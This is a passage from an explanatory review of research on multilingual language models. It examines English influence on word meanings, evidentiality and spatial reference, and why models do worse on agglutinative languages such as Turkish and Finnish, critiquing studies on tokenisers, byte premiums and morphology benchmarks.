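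The rates overstate how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because models had to give five meanings for each word and many of the translated words have fewer. Chinese *huǒchái* means only a matchstick, so at least four of the five answers must be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gave "sports match" as one of them and wrote about an important football matchstick that evening. Badanin and colleagues intend the rate only for comparing models, and it seems reliable for that, since four judge models ranked the 16 models almost identically. The absolute figures are less reliable. Gemini agreed with native speakers on only 77% of the meanings, and the average rate for Spanish was about 41%, twice the rate for French, Portuguese or Italian. A shortage of Spanish training text can't easily explain that difference, and Badanin and colleagues list gaps in their Spanish dictionary among the possible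 reasons.

To check whether the errors came from English, the researchers translated the rejected meanings from Llama models into English and compared them with an English dictionary. About 70% were valid English meanings, but this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers had chosen the words for having the most meanings in English, so even a random guess would have a fair chance of matching one of those meanings.

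A fairer test would also start from words with many meanings in another language. Russian *klyuch* means both a key and a spring of water, while English "key" can also mean part of a piano. German *Schlüssel* ("key") has neither the spring meaning nor the piano meaning. If models suggested piano keys for *Schlüssel* far more often than springs of water, the piano meaning would probably come from English.

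### "Play" in Sinhala

Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, uses *sellam* for playing for fun and *vādanaya* for playing an instrument. Abeykoon and colleagues report that when GPT-5.2 translated "The children play in the garden", its first choice used *vādanaya*. They think this happened because *vādanaya* is more frequent in English–Sinhala training data.

The example is a single sentence from the developers of a commercial translation system, who use it to show the kind of error their system corrects. They don't say how often the error occurs. Linguists who speak Sinhala natively judged only 27% of the system's changes to Sinhala translations to be improvements.

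If the frequency explanation is right, GPT-5.2 has learned both words and uses the more common one, and it hasn't merged their meanings. A preference for the common word should cause errors in only one direction, whereas a merged concept should cause them in both, so that the model would sometimes use *sellam* for a violin. Translating from Spanish would be another test, because Spanish also has separate verbs for playing games (*jugar*) and instruments (*tocar*). If the error disappeared, the ambiguity of the English sentence would be the cause.

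The English word "brother" has no direct equivalent in languages such as Korean and Hungarian, which have different words for older and younger brothers. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites work in which translation systems made significantly larger errors of meaning on sentences with words that lack a direct equivalent, in all five target languages. But a human translator who saw only the English sentence would also have to guess whether the brother was older or younger, so errors in translations from English can't show that a model lacks the distinction.

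### Sending Russian and Lingala texts through English

One way to measure the effect of English is to translate a text into English and back. *Метрики культурно-семантической эквивалентности для больших языковых моделей* (2026) ("Metrics of cultural and semantic equivalence for large language models") did this with 483 texts in Russian and 483 in Lingala, a language of the two Congos, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. An embedding model then turned the original and back-translated texts into vectors, which should lie close together when the texts have similar meanings.

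For each text, the researchers found the 20 nearest texts in the same language before and after the round trip. They scored the overlap between the two lists with the same ratio that Brinkmann and colleagues used for features. The average was 0.453 for Russian, so a typical text kept about 12 of its 20 neighbours, and 0.075 for Lingala, or about 3 of 20. The similarity between a text and its round-trip version was 0.92 in Russian and 0.33 in Lingala. The researchers conclude that English reorganises meaning, and much more so in a language with few resources.

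The Lingala result is probably explained more simply by limited training on Lingala than by English influence. The one Lingala round trip printed in full came back in Spanish, so at least some of the low scores must reflect GPT-4o mini writing in the wrong language. The embedding model may also represent Lingala poorly, and limited training would cause both problems.

The Russian result is harder to dismiss, but any translation there and back changes a text somewhat, and the researchers didn't test the same texts through a language other than English, such as French. If the Russian texts kept more of their neighbours that way, some of the loss would be due to English in particular.

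### Witnessed and reported events in Turkish

Turkish has two past-tense endings where English has one form. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali", and traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw him. Linguists write the endings as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for sounds that change to fit the word. Speakers also use *-DI* for things they haven't witnessed but are confident about.

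Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested that confidence. Every sentence reported something the speaker had learned from someone else, and only the trustworthiness of the source varied. One version began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and another "According to the lady next door, the water…". Seventy-five native speakers filled in the final verb. They used *-DI* in 48.5% of sentences with a trusted source and 36.5% of those with a less trusted one. For *-mIş*, the figures were 23.1% and 33.9%. The remaining answers had neither ending.

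Ten models then completed 200 such sentences in three formats: with no further guidance, with an instruction to use the past tense, and with a choice between the two forms. The table shows the percentage of *-DI* among answers with either ending, first for trusted and then for less trusted sources.

| Who answered | No guidance | Past tense requested | Choice of two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers | 67.7 → 51.8 | – | – |
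| Gemma-3-27B (general) | 98.5 → 88.9 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (general) | 94.7 → 89.0 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 81.0 → 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B (tuned on Turkish) | 98.8 → 91.9 | 100.0 → 97.8 | 60.0 → 44.0 |
| Novus-7B (tuned on Turkish) | 98.8 → 95.8 | 81.8 → 91.3 | 99.0 → 98.0 |

Turkish-focused models did no better overall. Gemma-3-27B was the only model with a statistically significant shift in the expected direction in both free-completion formats. Several Turkish-focused models produced almost no usable answers. Trendyol's produced none until it was given two forms to choose from, and then it always chose *-mIş*. Some of these failures may come from difficulty forming Turkish verbs at all. The comparison is also uneven because Gemma-3-27B is about three times the size of the largest Turkish-focused model tested. The study also did not include an untuned Gemma-2-9B, so its results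 don't isolate the effect of the Turkish tuning.

Karakaş and Şimşek describe the models' accuracy in the two-form task as close to chance. They counted *-DI* as correct for trusted sources and *-mIş* for the others, and the best model, the Turkish-tuned Gemma-2-9B, scored 58%. The native speakers' answers would also score 58% by that rule, because people often use either ending. The model's choice of ending shifted by 16 points between trusted and other sources, about as much as the speakers' did, though its shift wasn't significant after correction for testing several models. The gap between people and the best models may therefore be smaller than it appears from the accuracy figures.

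A model with a single English-style past tense would use the same ending whatever the source of the information. The heavy use of *-DI* in the free formats is consistent with this, but also with a model that prefers the ending it has seen most. The sentences can't show which explanation is right, because none of them contrasts something the speaker saw with something the speaker heard about, which is the distinction English lacks.

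A better test would add that contrast and a Turkish distinction that English shares, such as *okuyor* and *okur*, which differ roughly as "is reading" and "reads" do. If models kept those two apart but confused witnessed events with reported ones, too little training in Turkish would be a poor explanation for the confusion.

### In front of, behind, left and right

Suppose two balls lie on the floor, one beyond the other. English speakers usually call the nearer ball the one "in front". Hausa speakers, in West Africa, usually prefer to call the farther one "in front". Tamil speakers agree with English speakers about front and back but swap left and right, as if the ball were a person facing them. Linguists call the coordinate systems behind these descriptions frames of reference.

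Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested which convention models follow when they answer questions about images. In English, six of nine models preferred the English one. The team then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, with images of a basketball placed around an object such as a chair or a car. For each question, such as "Is the basketball in front of the car?", they compared the model's rescaled probability of answering yes, $\hat p$, with an ideal value that depends on the angle $\theta$ between the ball and the direction in question:

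$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_i - \frac{\cos\theta_i + 1}{2}\right)^2}$$

The conventions place "front" and "left" at different angles, so each gives a different error. The lowest error shows which convention the model follows.

| Convention | Questions in English | Questions in Tamil | Questions in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Tamil | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
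| Hausa | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three languages. This is better evidence of English influence than the other cases offer, because a model with little training data in a language should answer inconsistently. GPT-4o did so in Konkani, Kurdish and Amharic, where it had no clear preference, but in Tamil and Hausa it consistently gave the wrong answer that matched the English convention.

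The convention isn't exclusively English, though, since Spanish speakers also follow it. The questions also came from Google's translation service, so any mistranslated spatial word would affect the result. Lee and colleagues suspect that the training data may be responsible, because developers often machine-translate English image captions into other languages. If a caption used "in front of" by the English convention, a model trained on its translation would learn that convention in Hausa. Training a model on captions written by native Hausa speakers would test this explanation.

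Newer models have a more basic difficulty with viewpoints. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models text-only descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In every language, each model scored less than half as well on questions that required taking another viewpoint as on simple facts about the scene, except where its score on simple facts was already very low. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple facts and 23% on viewpoint questions. Native speakers who read the same descriptions got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language. Without the English and human results, a low score in Thai or Arabic might have looked like English bias.

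Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, compared "this" and "that" with Chinese *zhè* and *nà*. They collected 6,400 answers from 320 native speakers about scenes in which two people stand at opposite ends of a table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and one in the middle. One says "Eat that plate of fruit", and participants were asked which plates were left. English speakers took "that plate" to mean the one near the other person in 81.5% of answers. Chinese speakers were more evenly split, choosing that plate in 52% of answers and the one near the person talking in 44.5%. But when the other person said "this plate", Chinese speakers adopted that person's viewpoint in 86% of answers, compared with 62.5% for English speakers.

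The researchers report that five models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 Max, didn't reproduce the difference between the languages, and they describe this as English-centred reasoning. Their results support the finding but not the description. The models often answered that all three plates were left, which people almost never did, and GPT-5.1 gave the usual English answer for "that plate" in only 30% of its English responses. Some models' answers also varied a good deal between languages. When the other person said "this plate", Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the usual human answer in 48% of its English responses and in none of its Chinese ones. A model that defaulted to English would answer like English speakers in both languages, and none of the five did so even in English.

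## Why do models score worse on agglutinative languages than on fusional ones?

The weak results in Turkish could come from English influence, too little Turkish text, or some feature of Turkish that makes it hard to model. English can't influence a model trained only on Finnish, so testing monolingual models removes the first possibility. Arnett and Bergen found that these models also did worse on agglutinative languages such as Finnish and Turkish than on fusional ones such as Russian and Greek. English influence therefore can't explain the whole gap, and researchers disagree about what does.

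### Conflicting results since 2018

In *Are All Languages Equally Hard To Language-model?* (2018), Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues used translated text in 21 languages, so that every model had to predict roughly the same information. They tested n-gram models, which count short sequences, and LSTMs, a type of neural network that predates transformers. Some languages were harder to predict than others, and the team named complex inflection as a cause. Also in 2018, Gerz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested an LSTM in 50 languages, where it scored better on fusional languages than on agglutinative ones.

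In 2019 much of Cotterell's team tested this again with more languages and better models, and the link to inflection didn't hold up. In *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), the best predictors of difficulty were the number of distinct words in a text and, to a lesser extent, its length in characters. But a language that chains suffixes produces many distinct words (a single Turkish root can have millions of forms), so the second study may have measured the same difficulty through word counts.

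The tokeniser may also matter. *Morphology Matters* (2021) trained LSTMs on Bible translations in 92 languages. With byte-pair encoding, the models predicted text less well in languages that scored higher on several measures of morphological complexity. When words were split along linguistic lines, the models did better and complexity mattered less. But *Morphological Typology in BPE Subword Productivity and Language Modeling* (2024) reports lower perplexity with byte-pair encoding in languages that pack more into a word.

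Some of the disagreement may come from perplexity itself, which is averaged per token and so depends on how a tokeniser splits the text. Suppose a word has a surprisal of 12 bits. As one token, it has a perplexity of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Split into four tokens of 3 bits each, it has a perplexity of $2^3 = 8$, even though the model gives the word the same probability.

### Three places where the gap appears

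Arnett and Bergen first reanalyzed data from Gerz and colleagues, who had not controlled for the amount of training text in each language. After the number of training tokens was added to the regression, agglutinative languages still had higher perplexity ($p = 0.004$).

They then collected scores for five multilingual models (XGLM, BLOOM, mT0, MaLA and Llama 2) on benchmarks that included commonsense reasoning and sorting texts by topic. Fusional languages scored better, even after controlling for language family, model and task. Arnett and Bergen say they also controlled for the amount of training data, but the regression they describe doesn't include it, and they later call the unbalanced data a confound. English influence could also have contributed to the scores, because each model was trained on several languages.

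The third analysis, the most useful here, covers 1,989 monolingual models for 252 languages, with up to 12 models per language. The models came in three sizes, from 4.6 to 29.5 million parameters, and were trained on four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. Morphological type helped to predict perplexity even after accounting for model size and training data ($p < 0.001$), but the effect was much weaker once the regression included language family ($p = 0.02$). Arnett and Bergen label the statistic behind the second $p$-value $\chi^2$, which would give a $p$ of about 0.34. Treating it as an $F$ statistic, the usual output of such a comparison, gives the reported 0.02, so the label is probably wrong.

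Language family matters because many fusional languages are Indo-European, and many Indo-European languages have a lot of text and a long history of research. The third analysis fixed the amount of text but couldn't equalise its quality. Web text in any language also contains some English phrases and translations from English, so a "monolingual" model may still have had contact with English. But this is a poor explanation for the gap, because both groups of languages were exposed to it.

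### Do tokenisers cut words in the wrong places?

Arnett and Bergen tested three explanations, starting with where the tokeniser cuts words. If it cuts Turkish words somewhere other than between morphemes, the model may not learn as easily what the suffixes mean. Their test, MorphScore, checks whether a tokeniser cuts each word at one known morpheme boundary. Icelandic *samráðs*, for example, consists of *samráð* and *-s*. A tokeniser scores 1 if it cuts the word there and 0 if it cuts it only elsewhere. Words left whole aren't counted.

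MorphScore measures how well a tokeniser's cuts match the boundaries between morphemes. On monolingual tokenisers for 22 languages, half of them agglutinative and half fusional, the agglutinative languages averaged 66.3% and the fusional ones 53.3%. MorphScore also had no significant correlation with perplexity, though that comparison covered only 15 languages. Badly placed cuts therefore don't seem to explain why models score worse on agglutinative languages.

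Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that MorphScore checks only one boundary per word, which is too few for a language that chains suffixes. Turkish *arabaları*, "the cars" as an object, has two boundaries (*araba-lar-ı*). A tokeniser that splits it into *araba* and *ları* gets full marks, even though it leaves the plural and case endings joined. One that splits it into *arabalar* and *ı* gets zero, although it also finds one of the two boundaries.

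The table shows the share of all morpheme boundaries that newer tokenisers with a larger vocabulary found in words with at least three morphemes.

| Language | Boundary between stem and suffix | Later boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 45% |
| German | 89% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 71% | 44% |
| Finnish | 37% | 20% |
| Turkish | 33% | 28% |

In nearly every language, tokenisers are more likely to miss morpheme boundaries that come later in a word, so this problem isn't specific to agglutinative languages. But agglutinative languages have more words with later boundaries, and a missed cut between two short suffixes may leave neither recognisable. When Poelman and colleagues counted all the boundaries and penalised extra cuts, tokenisers did not do consistently better on either agglutinative or fusional languages.

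A later study makes it less likely that alignment is the main cause. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) extended MorphScore to 70 languages and compared its scores with the performance of five models on seven tasks. Alignment explained little of the difference in performance.

### Does a poor vocabulary explain it?

Tokenisers can also be inefficient in ways that have nothing to do with morphemes. Arnett and Bergen measured how many tokens each language needs for the same translated text, and how evenly each tokeniser uses its vocabulary. The second measure is Rényi entropy:

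$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_t p(t)^\alpha$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of the text made up of token $t$, and $\alpha$ is set to 2.5. Higher values of the measure mean that the token frequencies are more even.

Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens on average than fusional ones, but token count didn't predict perplexity. Their scaled entropy was also higher (0.547 against 0.488), but entropy accounted for only about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for morphological type. Tokeniser quality therefore seemed to play a small part at most.

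Poelman and colleagues found that the analysis code had entered every measurement three times. Repeating data $k$ times multiplies a $t$ statistic by about $\sqrt{k}$, so dividing the published values by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a rough correction. The $t$ statistic for the difference in token counts falls from 2.51 to about 1.45, which is no longer significant. The one for the difference in entropy falls from 5.17 to about 2.98, which is still significant. They also dispute that higher entropy is a fault, because earlier work on translation linked more even use of the vocabulary to better results.

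### Byte premiums

The third explanation is that researchers gave the languages unequal amounts of text without realising it. Computers store most text in an encoding called UTF-8, in which an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Khmer character three. "Book" takes four bytes, while Russian *книгу*, the same word as the object of a verb, takes ten. A language's byte premium makes the same comparison over long translated texts:

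$$\text{BP}_L = \frac{\text{bytes needed for a text in language } L}{\text{bytes needed for the same text in English}}$$

A language with a byte premium of 3 needs 30 megabytes for text that takes 10 in English. If a developer gives each language 10 megabytes of training data, that language gets a third as much content as English. Some premiums are as high as 5. Most of the effect comes from the script, but long words add to it, so agglutinative languages could be disadvantaged by both.

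To test this, Arnett and Bergen used models from *Goldfish*, in which Chang, Arnett and colleagues scaled the training text by byte premium. These are small monolingual models for 350 languages, each with 125 million parameters and trained on at most a gigabyte of text. Large multilingual models often do badly in languages with little text. In 24% of languages, XGLM, with 4.5 billion parameters, predicted text less well than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, did worse than the bigram model in 43% of languages. The small monolingual models predicted text better than these large models, so multilingual training can add losses beyond any gap that remains between monolingual models.

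The Goldfish models had an average perplexity of 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Arnett and Bergen concluded that scaling the data had closed the gap. They write in the published abstract that no morphological type has an intrinsic advantage or disadvantage in language modelling, and that dataset size can explain the differences in performance.

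### Did the gap really close?

The averages still differ by about 8%, in the same direction as before. A non-significant result means only that a difference this large could arise by chance if the language types were equal. It isn't evidence that they are equal, especially when perplexity varies so much between these languages.

The reported statistics don't fit together either. Arnett and Bergen give $t(137.36) = 1.180$ and $p = 0.077$, and Poelman and colleagues quote the same pair from the published version. A $t$ of 1.18 would give a $p$ of about 0.24, or 0.12 for a one-sided test. For $p$ to be 0.077, $t$ would have to be about 1.78, or 1.43 for a one-sided test. One of the two numbers must be wrong. A rough confidence interval shows what each would imply for the true difference in perplexity:

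| If this is correct | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 1.180$ | 9.3 | −7 to +29 |
| $p = 0.077$ (two-sided) | 6.2 | −1 to +23 |

Both intervals include zero, but they also include a gap of more than 20 points, well above the 11 that Arnett and Bergen measured, so the data can't distinguish between no gap and a large one. Outliers make the comparison less reliable still. Four of the models, three of them for agglutinative languages, had perplexities above 300, and averages and $t$-tests are sensitive to such extreme values.

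To show that byte premiums closed the gap, one would also need to know how large it was before. Arnett and Bergen report that morphological type predicted perplexity in the older models, but don't give the averages. They therefore compared a significant result with a non-significant one, which doesn't show that the gap shrank. Poelman and colleagues also point out that much else changed between the tests.

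| Explanation tested | Languages | Agglutinative / fusional | Tokeniser vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token boundaries | 22 | 11 / 11 | 32,000 |
| Tokeniser quality | 53 | 37 / 16 | 32,000 |
| Byte premiums | 149 | 85 / 64 | 50,000 |

Arnett and Bergen report 63 and 154 languages for the last two tests, but Poelman and colleagues found that the software had silently dropped languages with missing values. Only three languages appear in all three tests. The Goldfish models are also at least four times the size of the older ones and were trained on different text, so any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

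Another reason to doubt that byte premiums caused the gap is that the older models were trained on matching numbers of tokens, not bytes. If agglutinative languages need only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, their models were trained on only about 3.5% less content, which could hardly produce a gap that shows up across 252 languages. Byte premiums would matter much more where developers measure training data in bytes, as they often do for multilingual models.

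A cleaner test, proposed by Poelman and colleagues, would be to train two models for each language with the same tokeniser and architecture, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on that number multiplied by the language's byte premium. If the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages were clearly smaller in the second set of models, the premium would be responsible. But some of the premium comes from long words, which are part of what makes a language agglutinative, so scaling the data by it may compensate for morphology rather than show that morphology doesn't matter.

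The 8% difference in average perplexity is also an unreliable measure of the remaining gap. It corresponds to losses of about 4.97 and 4.89 per token, which differ by under 2%. If the Goldfish tokenisers also need 3.5% more tokens for agglutinative text, the total loss on the same content is about 5% higher. This estimate is rough because the 3.5% comes from the older tokenisers. Poelman and colleagues doubt that such comparisons work even with translated text, since one sentence can have several good translations. In their invented example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a question about playing chess. An English model has 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess", so which model looks better depends on the translation chosen.

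### More ways to continue a word

Poelman and colleagues suggest a different reason why agglutinative text might be hard to predict. After each token, a model has to spread its probability over everything that could come next. They count the different tokens that follow a given token $t$ inside words:

$$\text{AV}_R(t) = \big|\{t' \in V : f(t,t') > 0\}\big|$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, $f(t,t')$ is how often $t'$ comes directly after $t$, and AV stands for accessor variety. They do the same for the tokens before $t$, and they limit the count to a fixed number of occurrences so that frequent tokens don't dominate.

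On translated proceedings of the European Parliament, the average was 2.12 for English, 2.39 for French, 4.04 for German and 4.74 for Polish. The three agglutinative languages had higher averages, at 6.27 (Estonian), 6.69 (Hungarian) and 7.14 (Finnish). But the boundary between the types is gradual, since Lithuanian, a fusional language, had 6.26, almost the same as Estonian. The choices in agglutinative languages were also more evenly balanced, which makes each one harder to predict.

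Some of this difficulty may also exist in English, but between words instead of within them. A model has to predict each of the three words in "from our houses", while in Turkish it has to predict the same information within a single word. Agglutinative languages also ranked near the top when Poelman and colleagues ignored word boundaries, so spacing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But they didn't test whether accessor variety predicts how well models do in each language, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

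*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) adapted this idea into one of several measures for comparing tokenisers without training a model. Information-theoretic measures of this kind predicted how well models trained with different tokenisers would do, with rank correlations of up to 0.80. That result compares tokenisers, though, not types of language.

### How much the tokeniser can change

The tokenisers in Arnett and Bergen's tests each served one language. In a multilingual model, all languages share one vocabulary, and tokens that help one language take up room that another could use. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenisers to see who gains and who loses. In the main comparison, models had about 1.3 billion parameters and learned from the same mix of 31 languages, mathematics and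 code. They scored each language in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

Unlike perplexity, this score doesn't change just because a tokeniser cuts the same text into more pieces.

Changing the tokeniser changed every language's score more than rerunning the training did, and 16 of the 54 tokenisers were best for at least one language. The effect was larger for languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52). Chinese varied most, followed by Bengali and Korean. Of these three, only Korean is clearly agglutinative, so sensitivity to the tokeniser doesn't seem to follow morphological type. Script and amount of text vary together in this sample, and Meister and colleagues couldn't fully separate them.

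Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variation in scores, but this figure partly reflects the use of bits per byte as the unit and may understate the tokeniser's role. A byte carries less content in a language with a high byte premium, so two languages can have very different bits per byte even if a model handles both equally well. The figure can't show how much of the difference between Turkish and Russian comes from grammar.

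Leaving a language out of the text used to build the vocabulary hurt results for that language in every case. But giving all languages equal weight in that text, or giving the smallest ones the most, made results for the smaller languages worse, especially when training repeated the same data. One possible reason is that the extra tokens for these languages occur too rarely in training for the model to learn them well. More vocabulary probably helps a language only when there is enough training text in that language.

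### Translation quality in 124 languages

Models that are worse at predicting text in agglutinative languages may not be worse at the tasks people use them for, such as translation. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested translation from English into 124 languages, then repeated the comparison with six other source languages, including Turkish and Arabic. They used NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, and Tower+, a language model based on Google's Gemma 2 with extra training in translation. They couldn't find out how much text in each language the models were trained on, so they estimated it from the amount of text in that language in a web collection.

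Hirak and colleagues conclude that the type of the target language affects translation quality even after they account for data and script, though fewer features had a significant effect for Tower+ than for NLLB-200. Their study is the strongest evidence here against the view that data alone explains the differences, because it covers large models and many languages. It gives only limited support to the idea that agglutination is the problem, since only 2 of 11 measures of morphological complexity correlated significantly with quality in NLLB-200. Both describe how much information a language's words carry. Measures such as the number of forms per word, or the number of categories a verb can express, did not correlate significantly with quality.

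Eight of the 11 measures were available for only 33 languages, so the analysis may have missed some real effects. Two measures of word order had some of the strongest correlations. Agglutinative languages often differ from English in word order as well as in morphology (Turkish and Japanese put the verb last), so in a study that compares only the two morphological types, an effect of word order could look like an effect of suffixes.

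Some of the difference may also come from how a model chooses words after computing their probabilities. Translation systems usually write from left to right and keep a few of the most probable partial sentences at each step. Hirak and colleagues found that keeping more partial sentences produced noticeably more probable translations in languages of certain types. Scores obtained with the standard setting may therefore understate what the model can do in those languages.

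### Turkish ahead of Greek

On comprehension tests, models don't consistently score worse on agglutinative languages than on fusional ones. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested three models and 40 native speakers per language in 12 languages, using short scenarios followed by a question. One scenario says that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers for six of the 12 languages.

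| Language | Type | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Fusional | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Russian | Fusional | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| English | Little inflection | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Greek | Fusional | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | Agglutinative | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

All three models did better in Turkish, an agglutinative language, than in Greek, a fusional one, by 6 points for GPT-4o and 25 for DeepSeek-V3. They scored lowest in Greek and Japanese, which is agglutinative. None of them did best in English, and DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate in Turkish than in English. People scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so the questions themselves weren't much harder in Japanese or Greek.

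Moskvina and colleagues looked for explanations in a language's number of speakers, its script, and its similarity to Spanish and to English. Having more speakers helped most in languages with a non-Latin script, which fits Greek's low scores but not Japanese's. Similarity to Spanish went with higher accuracy in all three models. Similarity to English had a weaker effect in Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and went with slightly lower accuracy in GPT-4o. This is some evidence against a simple English advantage, but the team chose Spanish as a reference point because models did best in it. With only 12 languages, the effects of similarity to Spanish and to English are also hard to separate.

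The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two agglutinative languages are too few to say much about the type. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) covers newer models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 30 languages and 14 dialogue games. Each model plays the same set of about 400 games in every language, roughly 108,000 games in total. If a game could only be won or lost, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 7 points between two languages with 400 games each, so small gaps would need repeated runs to confirm.

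The benchmark's 30 languages include four agglutinative ones: Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Turkish. The first three are Uralic and the fourth is Turkic, while the European Union's official fusional languages are all Indo-European except Maltese. A low score in Finnish could therefore come from its suffixes or from its lack of close relatives in the training data, and even a benchmark this broad can't separate the two. A better comparison would match agglutinative languages from a well-represented family, such as Armenian, which is Indo-European, with fusional relatives that have a similar amount of text.

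## How well do models form words and agreement in agglutinative and fusional languages?

An overall score in Turkish or Greek reflects vocabulary, world knowledge and the tokeniser as well as grammar. In narrower tests, a model builds one inflected word or chooses between two sentences that differ in one ending. Current models usually choose the right sentence, but most are much less reliable when they have to write the form themselves. Few of these tests were designed to detect English influence, so finding the cause of the errors requires comparing several studies.

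### One Turkish word and its suffixes

Turkish speakers can express "if we had not spread it" (a stain or an infection, say) in a single word, *bulaştırmasaydık*.

| Piece | *bulaş* | *-tır* | *-ma* | *-sa* | *-ydı* | *-k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | get onto something | make it happen | not | if | past | we |

A model can put suffixes in the wrong order or give them the wrong vowels. Five suffixes have 120 possible orders, but the suffix for "not" (*-ma*) has to follow the one for "make it happen" (*-tır*), so no word can begin *bulaş-ma-tır*. Suffix vowels also adapt to the vowel before them, a rule called vowel harmony. After *değiş*, "change", the same suffixes become *-tir-me-se-ydi-k*, so *değiştırmasaydık* is wrong.

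A model can also leave out a suffix. Omitting *-ma* gives *bulaştırsaydık*, "if we had spread it", a correct word with the opposite meaning. *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025) lists missing case suffixes in Turkish among the minor faults of Llama 3.1 70B.

### Building words from their parts

Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Aya 23 and Qwen 2.5 on Turkish and Finnish in *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*. In one task, a model received a root and a shuffled list of suffixes and had to build the word. In the other, it had to judge whether a finished word was correct. The Turkish words had one to seven suffixes and the Finnish ones up to six. Each task also had a version with invented roots, so the models could not recall the whole word from training.

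GPT-4 did best, and the other models barely beat random ordering when building words. The table shows how many points GPT-4 was behind native speakers. In the judging task, a model got credit for a word only if it judged every version correctly, including up to four in the wrong order.

| Language | Task | Known roots | Invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Building the word | 43 | 51 |
| Turkish | Judging all versions | 19.1 | 46.5 |
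| Finnish | Building the word | 40.8 | 48.9 |
| Finnish | Judging all versions | 8.8 | 25.2 |

GPT-4's accuracy at building Turkish words fell to nearly zero as the number of suffixes grew. Some decline is normal for any imperfect system, because a model that placed each suffix correctly 80% of the time would get only $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ of seven-suffix words right. Native speakers showed no such decline, although only two people per language took the test.

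GPT-4 often attached suffixes in the order in which it received them. Given *hedef* ("target") with *-in*, *-diğ* and *-le*, it wrote *hedefindiğle* instead of *hedeflediğin* ("that you target") and supplied a translation for the incorrect word. When the prompt listed the suffixes in the right order, so that copying was enough, scores improved by up to 20%.

The team also examined about 180 wrong Turkish answers for each kind of root. With invented roots, 79% were not valid words, compared with 31% with known roots. However, 67% of the wrong answers with known roots contained pieces that weren't on the list. GPT-4 apparently fell back on common Turkish words it had seen, which has no obvious connection to English.

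These results are out of date, because newer models have replaced all four. The later Turkish and Tatar tests ask models to compare sentences, so there is less evidence on how well current models build long words. The earlier task also supplied each suffix with its vowels already adapted to the root, so it didn't test vowel harmony.

### Choosing between sentences in Turkish and Tatar

*TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on 16 areas of Turkish grammar, with 1,000 minimal pairs in each, and measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. EuroLLM 9B averaged 93.8% and Gemma 3 12B 93.6%. Two much smaller models trained only on Turkish did about as well: BERTurk, with 185 million parameters, scored 93.7%, and cosmosGPT, with 774 million, scored 93.6%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.0%.

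These averages somewhat overstate what the models know about grammar. In some areas, including passives and quantifiers, the wrong sentence has extra words, which lower its total probability whatever the model knows. A Goldfish model trained on only 5 megabytes of Turkish scored 100% on passives and 99% on quantifiers. Başar and Bisazza (2026), in *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that length and similar surface factors predict little overall but may still bias the results systematically. An uneven mix of suffixes in the pairs can also affect the results significantly.

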